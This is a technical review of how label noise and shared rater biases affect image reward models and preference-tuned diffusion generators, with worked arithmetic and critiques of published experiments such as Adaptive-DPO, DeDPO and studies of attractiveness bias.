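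Wu and colleagues report that HPS v2 predicts human preferences with 83.3% accuracy, while one human agrees with another 78.1% of the time and with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The fair human comparison depends on which labels were used to test the model. For each pairing of two generators, the model's accuracy is a multiple of 0.25%, apart from rounding, which corresponds to one pair in each of the test set's 400 groups. If the model had been scored against ten separate raters per pair, accuracy could vary in steps of 0.025%. The team therefore seems to have used one averaged label per pair. If so, the fair comparison is 85.0%, and the model is slightly worse than a typical rater at predicting the panel's preference. If the average includes the rater's own vote, however, the human figure is inflated, and removing that vote might close the gap.

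In the same results, HPS v2 does worse on images from VQGAN+CLIP than its overall accuracy suggests. Its accuracy is above the agreement rate between raters in all 36 pairings without VQGAN+CLIP, but below that rate in six of the nine pairings with it. When VQGAN+CLIP is paired with FuseDream, for example, raters agree 61.6% of the time but the model is right only 51.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Rater noise can't explain this, because one rater would be expected to match the majority at least 61.6% of the time. VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by adjusting it until CLIP, a general image-text model, gives it a high score. HPS v2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so it may overrate such pictures. But FuseDream also uses CLIP in this way, and HPS v2's accuracy is above the rater agreement rate in all of FuseDream's other pairings.

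### PickScore's "superhuman" accuracy

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it scored 70.5% and the human judges scored 68.0%, but a lead that small isn't reliable on 500 pairs. As they acknowledge, the judges didn't know what the prompt's author had in mind, so the result doesn't show that PickScore predicts what users want better than the users themselves could.

The comparison doesn't show that PickScore beats a group of outsiders either, unless the human answers were majority votes. PickScore had also trained on more than half a million choices by Pick-a-Pic users, while the paper doesn't mention the judges practicing on such choices.

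The scoring of ties may also have helped the model. A predicted tie earns at least half a point, so the best strategy is to predict a tie unless one image has more than a 50% chance of being the user's choice. The team tuned PickScore's tie threshold to maximize its score on a separate set of pairs. The human judges could also declare ties, but without any similar tuning.

The advantage also does not carry over to other datasets. On ImageRewardDB's test set, Ma and colleagues measured PickScore's accuracy at 61.6%, below the 65.3% agreement between two annotators.

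### Soft labels and ties

If a pair has several votes, a developer can preserve how close the vote was by training on the vote share instead of the winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines this kind of target, called a soft label, as an estimate of the true preference probability.

Soft labels need more than a few votes per pair. With three raters, a pair that divides the population 70 to 30 gets a unanimous vote 37% of the time. Pick-a-Pic and the HPD v2 training set have only one vote per pair, so they have no vote shares to use as soft labels. A developer can instead use label smoothing, which treats every label as, say, 80% certain, but this limits the score gap to 1.39 for both clear and close pairs.

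Handling ties requires a model with three outcomes. In a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model, image A wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta s - \ln k)$, where $k$ is greater than 1, B wins with probability $\sigma(-\Delta s - \ln k)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, sets $k$ to 5, so two videos with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time. It reports that the original Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the extension keeps those gaps near zero. A single value of $k$ doesn't account for differences in how readily raters declare a tie.

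### HPSv3's learned variance

HPSv3 predicts two numbers for each image, a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$. The chance of preferring image 1 is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all the scores that the two images might have:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \sigma(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1,\tau_1^2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2,\tau_2^2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

A standard approximation shows what the variance does:

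$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\pi(\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2)/8}}\right)$$

If the means differ by 2.20 and both standard deviations are zero, the model predicts a 90% chance that the image with the higher mean wins. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction is about 75%, close to the share of labels that the preferred image won in the flip example. The model can therefore fit noisy labels without pulling the means together. A wrong label also has less effect, since its gradient on the gap between the means falls from 0.90 to about 0.37.

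HPSv3 gives each image its own variance, which assumes that uncertainty depends on each image alone. But the same image can be easy to judge beside a blurry image and hard to judge beside a similar one. Su and colleagues note a similar assumption in the Bradley–Terry model, which treats preferences as depending only on each image's own quality and not on how the two interact. HPSv3's variance also can't correct errors that favour one side, because it spreads the scores symmetrically.

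Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary one on the same seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3, from 85.3% to 85.4% on HPD v2, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageRewardDB, and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. Most of these gains are very small. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested HPSv3 and reported 76.0% on HPDv3. That is 0.9 points below Ma and colleagues' result for the same model, a larger difference than the 0.6 points the new loss added on that dataset. Ma and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of label noise, so their comparison can't show whether the variance absorbs rater error.

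Liu and colleagues' reward model scores images with added diffusion noise. They let the variance grow with that noise, which raised average accuracy on four test sets from 70.7% to 71.5%. The variance does not depend on how much raters disagree about the image.

### Training only on clear pairs

Developers can also drop the pairs on which raters disagree, for example by keeping only those where at least eight of nine raters chose the same image. This removes many wrong labels, but it leaves the reward model with mostly easy pairs.

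| Population that prefers image A | Pairs kept | Kept labels that favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | Almost none |
| 80% | 44% | Almost none |
| 70% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 5% | 19% |

If the four kinds of image pair are equally common before filtering, the clearest kind makes up 57% of the pairs that remain and the closest only 3%. The few close pairs that remain are also misleading, because the filter keeps them only when the vote happens to be lopsided. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs therefore has few examples of the fine distinctions needed to compare several good images from one generator.

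Studies disagree on whether to filter out ambiguous pairs. In the simulations of *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier comparisons led to worse reward models, and the paper suggests that filtering may be necessary. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, for text, the best pairs to label were those with small predicted score gaps. But its labels came from a simulated rater, and people make the most mistakes on those pairs. Close pairs are probably worth keeping if they have enough votes for a soft label.

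For datasets with one vote per pair, Ma and colleagues used a different filter. They trained a model on a hand-picked set of high-quality pairs, used it to select pairs from HPD v2, and drew 250,000 of those at random for HPSv3. If the filter keeps only pairs whose labels match the model's predictions, it removes labels that reflect unusual tastes along with mistaken ones, and passes the model's errors on to the next model.

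### More votes or more pairs

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy several votes on each pair or single votes on more pairs. If a single label matches the crowd's majority preference 70% of the time, the majority of three votes matches it 78% of the time. A label's value for learning is roughly proportional to $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is its accuracy, so one label is worth 0.16 and the three-vote majority 0.32. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 0.48. Keeping the three votes as a soft label avoids most of this loss, but the reward model is still trained on fewer prompts and images.

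*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, for crowd labels in general, it is better to label many examples once than a few repeatedly if examples are cheap and workers are good enough. Generated images are cheap, so this favours the approach of Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 for training data. However, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), on finding objects in images, concludes that repeated labels don't always help but can be useful when the budget is tight.

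Adding more preference pairs does not help a reward model if the pairs are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated text pairs to a reward model's training data brought almost no improvement. But an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs from a curated collection beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A developer can also collect more human votes on the pairs that need them most. For *CropReward* (2026), a dataset of 106,995 pairs of photo crops, five AI models voted on each pair first. Two people then judged each pair on which the models were unanimous, and four or six judged each of the rest, depending on how divided the models were. If the people disagreed, another person reviewed the pair. This saves votes on easy pairs, but if all five models make the same mistake, only two people judge the pair unless they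 disagree.

Collecting more votes on near-ties is the least efficient way to improve training labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* describes such pairs in Pick-a-Pic as needing many votes to resolve, and it takes 385 votes to distinguish a 55–45 split from an even one. For training, one vote on each of 385 new pairs would usually be more useful. Repeated votes are more useful in a test set because they separate the reward model's mistakes from the raters'.

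## What tuned generators learn from noisy labels

Diffusion-DPO has no reward model to average out labeling errors, so each wrong label changes the generator's weights. Random errors still tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but they weaken what the generator learns.

### One reversed pair

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, write the Diffusion-DPO gradient for one pair at one denoising step as

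$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_w) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_l)\big]$$

where $z$ is the input to the logistic function. The bracket makes the preferred image more probable and the rejected one less probable. Reversing the label swaps the two images, so the update favours the wrong one. It also changes the sign of $z$, and with it the size of the update.

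When tuning starts, the generator is identical to its frozen copy, so $z$ is 0 and the factor $1-\sigma(z)$ is 0.5 for either label. A wrong label then exactly cancels a right one on the same pair. Later, wrong labels have larger gradients than right ones, as with the two cats earlier (0.69 against 0.31). If a fifth of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, $z$ stops growing at 1.39, the same limit as for a reward model's score gap.

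Uniform random errors therefore mostly keep the generator closer to where it started. Halving the score gaps has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty β, because only the ratio of the two matters. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred glossy images, and a generator tuned with β = 0.1 made 98% of its images glossy. With a fifth of the labels reversed at random, 92% of its images would be glossy.

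### Flipping the labels of Pick-a-Pic

Zhang and colleagues, who also collected the 25 votes on the cat-girl pair, ran the most direct experiment. They reversed a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 959,000 pairs, and used these labels to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. They then scored the generators' images with three reward models (ImageReward, PickScore and HPS) and an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's looks.

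The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 validation prompts. The last column shows how much of the improvement over the untuned generator remained across the four scores.

| Labels flipped | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPS | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | −0.15 | 20.58 | 5.16 | 26.02 | None |
| 0% | 0.16 | 21.05 | 5.31 | 26.43 | 100% |
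| 10% | 0.05 | 20.91 | 5.27 | 26.32 | 65–73% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 20.83 | 5.24 | 26.24 | 48–54% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 20.72 | 5.21 | 26.14 | 29–33% |

Even with 30% of the labels flipped, tuning improved all four scores. Zhang and colleagues overstate the harm when they describe the outcome as a total deterioration of performance. They point out that the ImageReward score becomes negative, but zero has no special meaning on this scale, and the untuned generator scored −0.15.

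For SDXL, the ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.79, 0.70 and 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the untuned generator. The tuned generator therefore kept 78%, 53% and 42% of its ImageReward improvement. The other scores changed less. With 0%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, PickScore was 22.52, 22.53 and 22.38, the aesthetic score was 5.89, 5.90 and 5.86, and HPS was 27.32, 27.21 and 27.09. Tuning had barely raised the aesthetic score, which was already 5.86 for the untuned SDXL. It is unclear whether flipping 10% of labels affected PickScore, because the paper lists the unflipped result as 22.52 in one table and 22.62 in another.

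### Flips on top of existing errors

The original dataset already contains wrong labels, so random flips correct some errors and create others. If 20% of labels are wrong at first, flipping a random 20% of all labels makes 32% wrong (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). The remaining signal is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. It falls from 0.6 to 0.36 because the flips multiply it by 0.6.

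Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels should leave 80%, 60% and 40% of the original signal. If improvement is proportional to signal, it should fall to the same percentages. SDXL's ImageReward results are close to this prediction, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's are about ten points below it. The shortfall may not mean much, because the paper reports a single value for each setting, without a confidence interval. The score also may not rise in proportion to the signal.

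The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much existing label errors reduce the gains from tuning. If 20% of Pick-a-Pic's labels are wrong, and wrong in the same random way, correcting them all would raise Stable Diffusion 1.5's improvement in ImageReward from 0.31 to about 0.52. The true error rate is unknown because each pair has only one vote.

### Why real errors differ from random flips

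Flipping labels uniformly at random reverses easy pairs as often as hard ones. People rarely choose a badly distorted image over a clean one, but they often pick the slightly worse of two good images, and training on that mistake does a generator little harm. Suppose half the pairs have a quality gap of 3 and half a gap of 0.2. If 20% of labels are wrong in both groups, the wrong labels account for 20% of the total gap. If raters instead get 5% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones wrong, the overall error rate is still 20%, but the wrong labels account for only 7% of the gap, so the flip experiment overstates the harm.

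Flipping labels to simulate noise understates the harm when raters share a mistake, such as overlooking deformed hands, because those errors don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels probably depend on factors such as the difficulty of the pair, and that their flips don't reproduce this.

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared random and patterned label errors at about the same rate. They used 5,000 pairs from FiFA, a filtered collection of human preferences, and kept the original labels on a quarter of them. For the rest, they used either labels from Qwen, a vision-language model that matched the human choice about 80% of the time, or the human labels with 20% flipped at random. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with ordinary DPO reached a PickScore of 21.71 with Qwen's labels and 21.49 with the random flips.

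Random errors did more damage here than patterned ones. One possible reason is that Qwen's mistakes fell mostly on close pairs. Another is that some of its labels may have counted as mistakes only because the user's choice was unusual, when Qwen had picked the image that most people would prefer and PickScore would score higher.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive-DPO, uses the generator to find doubtful labels. A generator tuned with Diffusion-DPO also works as a preference classifier, because its denoising errors on a pair of images can be used to predict which one is preferred. Networks usually learn the common pattern in their data before they memorise exceptions, so a label that contradicts the generator's prediction is more likely to be an exception.

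The method compares $M$ versions of the generator, namely the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. For each pair, $\ell_m$ measures how strongly version $m$ favours the labelled winner relative to the frozen copy. The method calculates

$$c = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\ell_m-\bar\ell)^2$$

$$u = s\,c, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+k_1u}$$

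Here $c$ is high when the versions contradict the label, and $s$ is high when they differ from one another. The weight $W$ multiplies the pair's loss. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team set ρ to 15 and $k_1$ to 10. Another loss term requires a larger margin on trusted pairs, but removing it lowered ImageReward only from 0.43 to 0.41.

For example, two versions with invented values of −0.2 and −0.8 both contradict the label. Then $c$ is 0.98, $s$ is 0.18 and the weight is 0.36. If the values are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, $c$ is 0.02 and the weight is 0.96.

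Because the formula multiplies $s$ by $c$, it can fail to reduce the weight of the most obviously wrong labels. If both versions give −0.5, for example, they contradict the label equally firmly, but $s$ is 0 and the label keeps its full weight. This problem doesn't arise if the versions differ enough in practice.

Even so, Adaptive-DPO did well on flipped labels. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with this method had ImageReward scores of 0.39, 0.34 and 0.31. Robust-DPO, an earlier method designed for random flips, scored 0.11, 0.03 and −0.02, hardly better than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that flipped pairs were more common among those with a high $u$.

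With no labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43 and ordinary DPO 0.16. The benefit was smaller for SDXL, where the scores were 0.95 and 0.87. Some of the benefit probably comes from discounting real labeling errors, but this evidence is weaker because nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong. The score also depends heavily on the weight formula. A sigmoid version scored 0.07, below ordinary DPO, and one based on the square root of $u$ scored 0.21.

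*ViPO* suggests that such methods matter less when the data are better. It introduces Poly-DPO, another adaptive variant of DPO, and a dataset of a million image pairs from recent generators. Poly-DPO helped on Pick-a-Pic v2, but on the new dataset its best setting was identical to standard DPO. The two datasets also differ in resolution and prompt variety, so label quality may not be the only reason.

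### Labels that combine several criteria

A careful rater's label can still be wrong about part of the picture. When the elf-eared cat wins on looks, Diffusion-DPO also teaches the generator to leave out the horns. Liu, Li and colleagues analyse this one criterion at a time. For a criterion such as prompt match, let $p_a$ be the share of pairs on which the overall winner is also better by that criterion, and $p_c$ the share on which it is worse. If the updates from the two groups have average sizes $m_a$ and $m_c$, the variance of the progress per update is at least

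$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

The bound is too weak to establish their conclusion that the generator's weights oscillate and that tuning converges to a poorer result. If 80% of pairs agree with the criterion and all updates have size 1, average progress is 0.6 per pair, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging over a batch of 128 independent pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, so nearly every batch update still improves the criterion. Conflicting pairs slow learning on that criterion, as random errors do, but needn't prevent it.

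Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. They scored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore, HPSv2, an aesthetic predictor and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. They then ran ordinary DPO on random pairs, only on pairs where the criteria did not conflict, or only on pairs where they did. The table shows how often each tuned generator's image scored higher than the untuned generator's. MPS is another preference model.

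| Pairs used | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.1% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Without conflict | 83.6% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| Only with conflict | 62.0% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% |

Tuning worked best on pairs where the criteria didn't conflict, including on ImageReward and MPS, which were not used to select the pairs. Tuning on the conflicting pairs still improved every score, so their labels are useful. They can also show how a rater weighs looks against prompt match, which a rater's choice can't show when one image is better by every criterion.

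Jang and colleagues' own method keeps the conflicting pairs. During training, the generator receives a five-entry list of which image won on each criterion, including the human choice. At generation time, the user requests an image that wins on all five. The method averaged about 81% on the six scores, and 77% when trained only on conflicting pairs.

One of their diagnoses is questionable. On pairs where people chose the image with the lower aesthetic score, ordinary DPO's predictions matched the aesthetic score only 35% of the time, which they describe as degradation. But DPO was trained to match the human choices, and, ties aside, its predictions must have done so on the other 65% of these pairs.

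### Training first on pairs where the scores agree

Semi-DPO, the method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, starts by selecting pairs on which five models (PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor) all agree with the human label. About 21% of the pairs without ties in Pick-a-Pic v2 pass (176,999 of 851,293). Semi-DPO tunes the generator on these pairs and sets aside the human labels on the rest.

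The tuned generator then labels the remaining pairs, separately for different denoising steps. Early steps determine an image's composition and later ones its details, so one image can be better at the early steps and the other at the later ones. The method keeps only confident predictions, retrains the generator on them together with the selected pairs, and repeats. Two rounds raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.80 and then 0.82.

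ImageReward helped choose the training pairs, however, so some of the gain in ImageReward score is to be expected. GenEval is a more independent test because it checks whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear in the image. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Semi-DPO scored 47.3 on GenEval and Diffusion-DPO scored 43.0, but with SDXL the scores were 58.4 and 58.0. On T2I-CompBench++, another test of prompt match, SDXL tuned with Semi-DPO did worse than SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO in four of seven categories, including colour and texture. Semi-DPO's benefit to prompt match is therefore clear for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but doubtful for SDXL.

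### Correcting synthetic labels

DeDPO addresses a different problem, in which a developer has human labels for a few pairs and AI labels for many. It measures the AI's errors on the human-labelled pairs and uses them to correct the loss on the whole set. In practice, each human-labelled pair gets a new training target:

$$\hat w = g + \frac{n_h+n_s}{n_h}\,(y-g)$$

Here $y$ is the human label and $g$ is the AI label, each 0 or 1, and $n_h$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of pairs with and without a human label. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, the fraction is 4. The target doesn't change where the two labels agree, but it becomes 4 where the human label is 1 and the AI label is 0. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-\hat w$, so at the start of tuning its magnitude for such a pair is seven times that for an ordinary pair (3.5 against 0.5).

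Pham and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, what the loss would be if humans had labeled every pair. The correction therefore removes the AI's bias but keeps any bias in the human labels. It also magnifies a human misclick on any pair the AI labeled correctly.

The PickScore results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Labels | Ordinary DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | Not applicable |
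| 5,000 human | 21.88 | Not applicable |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from Qwen (about 80% match) | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from CLIP (about 50% match) | 21.46 | 21.90 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 human with 20% flipped | 21.49 | 21.72 |

With Qwen's labels, DeDPO matched the result of using human labels throughout. Its result with CLIP's labels makes this harder to interpret. CLIP's labels match people half the time, so they carry almost no information, and DeDPO should at best match the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone. It scored 21.90. The extra improvement must come from something else, perhaps the larger gradients on the human-labelled pairs. Tuning on those pairs alone with equally large gradients would test that.

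The last row is also puzzling. Labels with 20% random errors should be more useful than CLIP's, but DeDPO scored lower with them than with CLIP's, and slightly lower than ordinary DPO did without any extra labels. Repetition may be part of the reason. The generator went through the 5,000 pairs about 26 times, enough to memorise individual wrong labels, while Zhang and colleagues' training run made fewer than two passes over their data.

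### Flipping a reward model's comparisons

*Pref-GRPO* tunes a generator by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the generator makes eight images and a reward model compares every pair. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons it wins, rescaled by the spread of these shares across the eight images.

To test robustness, the researchers reversed each comparison with 10% probability while tuning the generator FLUX.1-dev. Its score on UniGenBench, their test of how well images match their prompts, rose from 61.3 to 67.9 with the reversals and to 69.5 without them, so the generator kept 81% of the improvement. It kept 80% on PickScore and 95% on GenEval.

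This result provides little evidence about the effect of errors in human labels. The flips changed the reward model's decisions after it was trained, and each group of images got new flips, so the generator was not trained on the same error repeatedly. A reward model that had learned a mistake from its training labels would repeat it in every group. Averaging seven comparisons per reward also weakens the flips' effect. If the reward model ranks the eight images consistently, rewards with 10% flips have a correlation of about 0.92 with the originals.

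The paper puts the typical rate of human disagreement at roughly 10%, but two raters disagree about a third of the time when the images are of similar quality.

### What the remedies do to minority taste

Zhang and colleagues define minority labels to include both mistakes and valid but unusual preferences, and Adaptive-DPO reduces the weight of both. In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues also count individual preferences as noise. Suppose 60% of users prefer glossy images and 40% prefer plain ones. If glossy votes get a weight of 0.96 and plain votes 0.36, as in the worked example, the generator learns from the equivalent of an 80–20 split. Tuning already exaggerates a small majority, and this weighting exaggerates it further.

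Semi-DPO can reverse a vote instead of only reducing its weight. The user who chose the right-hand cat-girl image disagreed with 18 of 25 onlookers. That label stays in the first stage only if all five models also rank that image higher. Otherwise, the generator may later replace it with the opposite label.

DeDPO better preserves unusual tastes among the human labels, since it gives extra weight to people who disagree with the AI, and on average they count in proportion to their numbers. In *Pref-GRPO*, a single reward model evaluates every image, so a minority's taste counts only as far as that model has learned it. Jang and colleagues keep the human choice but also require the finished generator to do well on the four automatic scores.

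All these methods still produce a generator for an average user. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an alternative called PPD. A vision-language model summarises a user's taste from a few of their choices, and the generator receives this summary along with the prompt. DPO training then treats each label as evidence about the person who gave it, so one person's preference for plain images no longer conflicts with another's preference for glossy ones.

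### Judging a generator with similar labels

Most of these results depend on reward models trained on the same kind of labels as the generators. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so if Pick-a-Pic's users overrate saturated colours, a generator tuned on their choices will produce images with such colours, and PickScore will give those images high scores.

This matters less for the flip experiment than for the remedies. The flip experiment tested how much of the original labels' signal reached the generator, and a lower PickScore after flipping shows that less of it did. A higher PickScore is much weaker evidence for a method that discards labels because they conflict with PickScore. Zhang and colleagues compared Adaptive-DPO with a majority-voting method, which relabelled the dataset by a vote of the original label and their four evaluation scores. Voting had a built-in advantage because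 it used those scores to choose the training labels, but it reached an ImageReward score of only 0.32. Adaptive-DPO, which never uses the scores in training, reached 0.43.

Higher scores can also accompany worse images. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the winning images, its ImageReward score was 0.31, almost twice that of Diffusion-DPO, but they judged its images to be of low quality.

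*Pref-GRPO* contains a clearer case. Its researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev to maximise HPSv2's score. The images became oversaturated, and around step 160 their quality collapsed while the score kept rising. Evaluating the tuned generator with other reward models did not expose the problem:

| Test | Untuned | Tuned on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic | 6.13 | 6.20 |
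| GenEval | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| UniGenBench | 61.3 | 58.8 |

The first three scores weren't used in the tuning, and the paper treats them as independent measures of quality. All three rose, but scores fell on both tests that check an image's content against its prompt. Reward models can share a weakness, so using several doesn't guarantee an independent check.

A vision-language model can serve as the judge instead. Pham and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare SDXL images for 200 prompts. It preferred DeDPO's images about 57% of the time and those from a generator tuned entirely on human labels roughly 30% of the time. The questions, which covered overall preference, visual appeal and prompt match, came from the original evaluation of Diffusion-DPO, where people answered them.

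*Pref-GRPO* checked its AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, against people. Five annotators answered 400 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained what its prompt asked for, and the judge matched the majority answer 83% of the time. This agreement supports the UniGenBench results, but it doesn't show which tuned generator's images people would choose.

Collecting new votes would be a fairly low-cost way to test whether label noise makes a tuned generator worse. A researcher could tune one generator on the original labels and another with 20% of the labels flipped, then show people one image from each for every prompt, in random order. If people prefer the image from the generator tuned on the original labels 55% of the time, about 780 prompts with one vote each would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The raters should come from outside the pool that labelled the training data,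 since the same people would bring the same biases to the test.

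## Shared rater biases in reward models and generated images

Training treats a tendency that most raters share as a sign of quality. Faces are a good test of this because psychologists have long known that people credit attractive strangers with other virtues, such as kindness and intelligence. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether this halo effect also affects judgements of image quality, and traced it from human rankings to generated faces.

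### Ranking faces under two instructions

The team recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

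The main test compares only the two photographs in each set. Neither contains a generator's mistakes, so someone judging fidelity has little reason to favour the better-looking person. For each participant, the team averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was, which avoids treating one person's 20 rankings as independent evidence. The higher-ranked photograph was more attractive on average under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference).

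Attractiveness was more strongly linked to rank under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. The evidence that the instruction's wording affects this link is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the link exists.

There are two reasons to be careful with the main result. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just put a face first may have given it a higher rating to match. About nine people saw each set, so comparing each person's ranking with the other participants' ratings could remove this problem. The photographs may also differ in ways that affect both judgements. CelebA-HQ's labels mark none of them as blurry, but flattering light can make a portrait look both more professional and more attractive.

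### A simulated lead of 124 Elo points

To estimate how attractiveness could affect an Elo leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues treated the photographs and the generated faces as two competing generators. They selected the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, and replayed the participants' choices in 10,000 random orders. They then did the same with the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face.

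| Instruction | Lead of attractive generated faces over less attractive photographs | Lead of attractive photographs over less attractive generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 Elo points means winning about 67% of comparisons. The second contest was much closer, partly because the attractiveness gap was only 9.8 points, compared with 33.8 in the first. If the Elo lead rises linearly with that gap, the two results imply 3.1 Elo points per point of attractiveness. Generated faces would lead by about 19 Elo points when both faces were equally attractive, and attractiveness would account for the other 105 points of the lead in the first contest.

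The paper gives a standard error of 0.6 for the average ratings, but this measures only the variation caused by the order in which the program replayed the votes. With 47 people and 20 sets, there were 940 comparisons. Even if these were all independent, the interval around the 124-point lead would be about ±24. The 12-point lead in the reverse contest and the 14-point difference between the two instructions in the first contest could easily be due to chance.

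Mannering and colleagues use the simulation to illustrate a possible weakness of leaderboards, not to measure one. Competing generators probably differ much less in attractiveness than these hand-picked faces do. By the same rough estimate, a generator whose faces were 5 points more attractive would gain about 16 Elo points, and only on prompts that ask for people.

Collecting more votes on each pair would make the bias worse if the developer kept only the majority's choice. If 67% of raters prefer the more attractive face in every pair, that face is chosen 67% of the time with one rater per pair, and 94% of the time with a majority vote of nineteen.

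### Attractiveness in reward scores

The team next tested whether reward models had learned the same tendency. They edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a program that strengthened or weakened one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". The reward models then scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face".

Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models. The exception was ImageReward, for which narrow eyes had the strongest correlation (−0.39) and attractiveness the fourth strongest (0.30). The table also shows results for ordinary generated faces, from a separate test of 50,000 images from five generators.

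| Reward model | Correlation on edited portraits | Correlation on generated faces | After the score correction described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.35 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Not tested | Not tested |

The correlations on generated faces are much lower. A correlation of 0.68 means that attractiveness accounts for 46% of the variation in scores, while at 0.35 it accounts for 12%, and at 0.07 for less than 1%. The edited portraits had the same caption and similar framing, so little else could affect the scores. Generated images also vary in pose, background and how well they match the prompt. The team also measured attractiveness in them with a neural network that correctly classified about 81% of photographs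 labelled attractive or not, and its errors would lower the correlation. The figures for generated faces are a better guide to how much attractiveness affects scores in everyday use.

The editing program may also have changed more than attractiveness. It learned what "attractive" means from labelled celebrity photographs, so strengthening that attribute may make a face look younger or its skin smoother. The team therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs for HPSv3, chosen because its training data included photographs, and found a correlation of 0.35 in each of two collections.

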